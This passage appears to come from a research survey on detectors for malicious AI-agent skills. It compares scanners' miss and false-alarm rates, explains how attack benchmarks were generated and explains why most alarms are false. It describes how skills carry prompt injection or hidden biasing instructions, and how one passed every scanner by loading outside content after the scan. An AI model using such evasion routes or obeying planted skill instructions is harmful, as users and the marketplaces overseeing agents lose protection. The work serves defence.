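The data also can't show which scanner is right when the scanners disagree, because the release contains no human labels. ClawScan's verdict is a poor substitute, since it is partly based on the scanners' own results.

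### Six detectors on labeled skills

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors in November 2026. Marketplaces use four of them, and the other two, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, are community projects that had done well in earlier tests. The test set had 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. The team left out real-world skills it judged risky or suspicious, because the detectors don't clearly separate those categories.

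The detectors report results differently, so the team had to decide what counted as blocking a skill. The ranges in the table cover three language models: Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

| Detector | What counted as a block | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills blocked |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| ClawHub's own rules | A "malicious" verdict | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security (rules only) | A "block" verdict | 14.9% | 50.4% |
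| Cisco, rules only | Any finding rated high or critical | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco with a model | Any finding rated high or critical | 4.9–11.9% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | Advice not to install | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with a model | Advice not to install | 5.8–31.3% | 7.0–22.2% |
| skill-vetter | Advice not to install | 5.4–7.6% | 6.3–30.8% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | A safety score of 60 or less out of 100 | 12.5–20.2% | 7.3–13.6% |

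Skill-vetter, an agent skill that guides a coding agent through a review, had the best overall result. With Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the benign ones. With GPT-5.4, it blocked 30.8% of the benign ones, so a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on the model it uses. ClawHub's rules missed 92.6% of the malicious skills, but a "suspicious" verdict didn't count as a block. ClawHub also uses other scanners, so this isn't the miss rate of the whole marketplace.

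When a detector that used a model failed to flag a malicious skill, it had usually found the problem but rated the threat too low or dismissed it. This accounted for 64% to 90% of the misses, depending on the detector. For example, AI-Infra-Guard found that a finance skill contained instructions to bias company valuations, but treated them as a compliance issue outside its scope.

Access to credentials or local files and settings triggered 36% of the findings that led to false alarms. Nearly half of those findings concerned normal use of a service, such as logging in.

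Yang and colleagues then added instructions to skill-vetter to address these mistakes. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 300 new skills from *MalSkillBench*, half of them malicious. The number of benign skills it blocked fell from an average of 66 to 9, and the number of malicious skills it missed fell from 11 to 6. So at least some of these errors are fairly easy to fix.

However, results on one set of attacks may not carry over to another. The original skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 did best in the main test, but when the team tried it on SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark they hadn't used before, it missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills (71%). With the added instructions, it missed 114.

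Individual verdicts can also change from one run to the next. The team ran the model-based detectors three times with Qwen3.6, and their overall scores were mostly stable. But on one set of 129 real-world skills, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict for 64.3% of the skills and SkillSpector for 57.4%. Verdicts changed much less often on most of the generated test sets.

### Where the test skills come from

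*MalSkillBench* has 3,944 malicious skills. The team collected 703 from public sources, took 27 from the test suites of existing detectors and generated the other 3,214. It made the generated skills as follows:

1. The team defined 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behavior and location within the skill.
2. For each combination, a language model adapted a documented attack and placed it in a skill modeled on a real, harmless one.
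3. A coding agent ran the result in a sandbox.
4. The skill entered the benchmark if the records matched an expected sign of the attack, or if a second model was at least 70% confident that the attack had appeared. Otherwise the first model could revise it, up to three times.

Two researchers checked 300 of the accepted skills and agreed with every label. That is better evidence than most test sets have, but some labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues later found two generated skills with no malicious content in their files. The labels are probably least reliable for prompt injection. It may leave no trace in the system records, so those labels depend mainly on the second model's judgment.

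The team ran the generated skills and discarded the 543 whose attacks it couldn't confirm. Some of those attacks may work only under particular conditions, so a detector's score on the remaining skills is weak evidence of how well it finds attacks of that kind.

The real-world samples have a different weakness, which is that two accounts published 81% of them. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, only 193 of the 703 were left, and they confirmed 148 of those as malicious. A detector that recognises one large campaign can therefore score very well:

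| Detector | Recall on all 3,944 malicious skills | Recall on the 703 real-world skills |
| :- | :- | :- |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| Cisco with a model | 92.7% | 98.2% |

VirusTotal found 99.3% of the real-world skills that delivered malware, by far the largest group, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials.

*MalSkillBench* concludes that testing only on real-world samples is misleading. The full benchmark can mislead too, because its mix of attacks reflects the 108 combinations its designers chose, and attackers have no reason to follow that mix. For someone mainly worried about another attack like ClawHavoc, VirusTotal might be more useful than its 21.6% suggests.

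The benchmark's 4,000 harmless skills are popular ones that had passed ClawHub's screening. VirusTotal flagged only four of them, but it is part of that screening, so skills it had flagged were less likely to be in the sample. The detector with the highest F1, a scanner from the software company Sentry, found 98.4% of the malicious skills and flagged 23.4% of the harmless ones. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection, but in its results Sentry's scanner found 97.6% of those attacks.

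Training on generated samples can also make a detector less reliable. If one project writes most of the malicious examples and another supplies the harmless ones, a classifier can learn to recognise each project's style instead of malicious behaviour. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged 13 sources in *MaliciousSkillBench* and found 34 skills that one source labeled malicious and another benign. They excluded these and trained simple text classifiers on the rest. On sources absent from training, the best classifier still found 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of benign ones, much like SkillScreen.

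### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector finds 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1.9% of the skills in a marketplace are malicious, a scan of 10,000 skills would go like this:

1. There are 190 malicious skills, and the detector finds 171 of them.
2. There are 9,810 harmless skills, and the detector flags about 490 of them.
3. Of the 661 alarms, 171 are correct, or about 26%.

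In general, if a share *p* of skills are malicious, *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is its false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The share of malicious skills makes an enormous difference to the same detector:

| Share of skills that are malicious | Correct alarms |
| :- | :- |
| 60% (as in Yang and colleagues' test) | 96% |
| 1.9% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

An alarm is still useful when 1.9% of skills are malicious, because it raises the chance that a skill is malicious to about one in four. A pass lowers that chance to 0.2%, since 19 of the roughly 9,340 skills the detector clears are malicious.

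If 1.9% of skills are malicious, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.7% for half the alarms to be correct. None of the model-based detectors in Yang and colleagues' test had a rate below 6.3%. Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real attacks. *MalSkillBench* combined a strong skill scanner with two tools built for other purposes. When all three had to agree, they flagged 1.2% to 1.6% of harmless skills but found 36% of malicious ones. With 1.9% of skills malicious, about a third of their alarms would be correct.

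Warnings are far more common on ClawHub than in this example. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's results for 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8% of them. If 1.9% of the skills were malicious, at most about 4% of those warnings could be about a malicious skill. The others may still be justified, because SkillSpector also looks for weaknesses that an honest author might leave in a skill.

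Checking a skill against the rest of its project can help separate false alarms from real threats. *Context Matters* did this for 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, checking whether the skill fitted the surrounding code and documentation. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That low rate depends heavily on a language model's judgment. Two people reviewed 18 of the repositories and found them all benign, but a sample that small can't rule out a non-benign rate as high as 15%.

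### What can change after a scan

Like a clean sandbox run, a scanner's verdict doesn't cover later changes. In June 2026, AIR's demonstration skill passed every scanner the company tried, although The Next Web reports that it relied on outside content that could change after the scan. Air Security counted 17,822 skills with untrusted outside instructions. According to Li and colleagues in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, those skills have 6.7 million installations in total.

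Some marketplaces only link to a skill's GitHub repository. If the repository's owner changes their username, someone else may be able to claim the old name and publish different files there. *Context Matters* found 121 skills that depended on seven such repositories. The researchers reserved the old usernames to keep attackers from taking them. ClawHub is less exposed because it distributes its own copies of skills.

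**Rescanning** can catch a changed file, or malware that nobody recognised the first time. It misses changes to outside content unless the scanner checks that too, and users remain at risk between the change and the next scan. With detectors as inconsistent as AI-Infra-Guard, a new verdict may not mean that the skill has changed. Marketplaces also have to act on what they learn, because passing results can stay up after a skill has been exposed, as they did for TrojanPony's fake ponytail skill.

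**Version pinning** prevents silent updates to a skill's own files. An installer can enforce it with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the files, which changes if anyone edits them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also proposes forbidding agents to edit a loaded skill without a person's approval. Any approved edit would create a new version that needs verification before the next session.

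Pinning only works if the installer checks what it receives, and the agents affected by Plugin4Shell skipped that check. Pinning also keeps out security fixes until someone approves them, and it doesn't freeze web pages or online services that the skill uses. Version numbers can also miss changes in MCP servers. In tests for *ProbeID* (2026), seven tools on 16 servers began giving different responses to identical requests, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Nobody established that any of these changes was an attack. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that the MCP registry doesn't record versions of tool definitions, so the registry's data can't reveal a change in what a tool does.

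**Human review** works best for judging purpose, such as whether a skill has a good reason to send data to a particular company. But ClawScan marked 25,504 skills as suspicious, and at ten minutes each, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to review them. Marketplaces could start with the most popular skills or those on which scanners disagree. Koc and colleagues suggest having people label the disputed cases, but haven't committed to doing it.

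Reviewers also have to look beyond a skill's code. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) gave cybersecurity students three skills with harmless scripts but risky instructions or settings. One skill let the agent act without asking for consent each time. The students needed guidance to look past the code and consider what they would be allowing the agent to do. Afterwards, the 11 who answered the surveys felt more confident about evaluating skills, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions.
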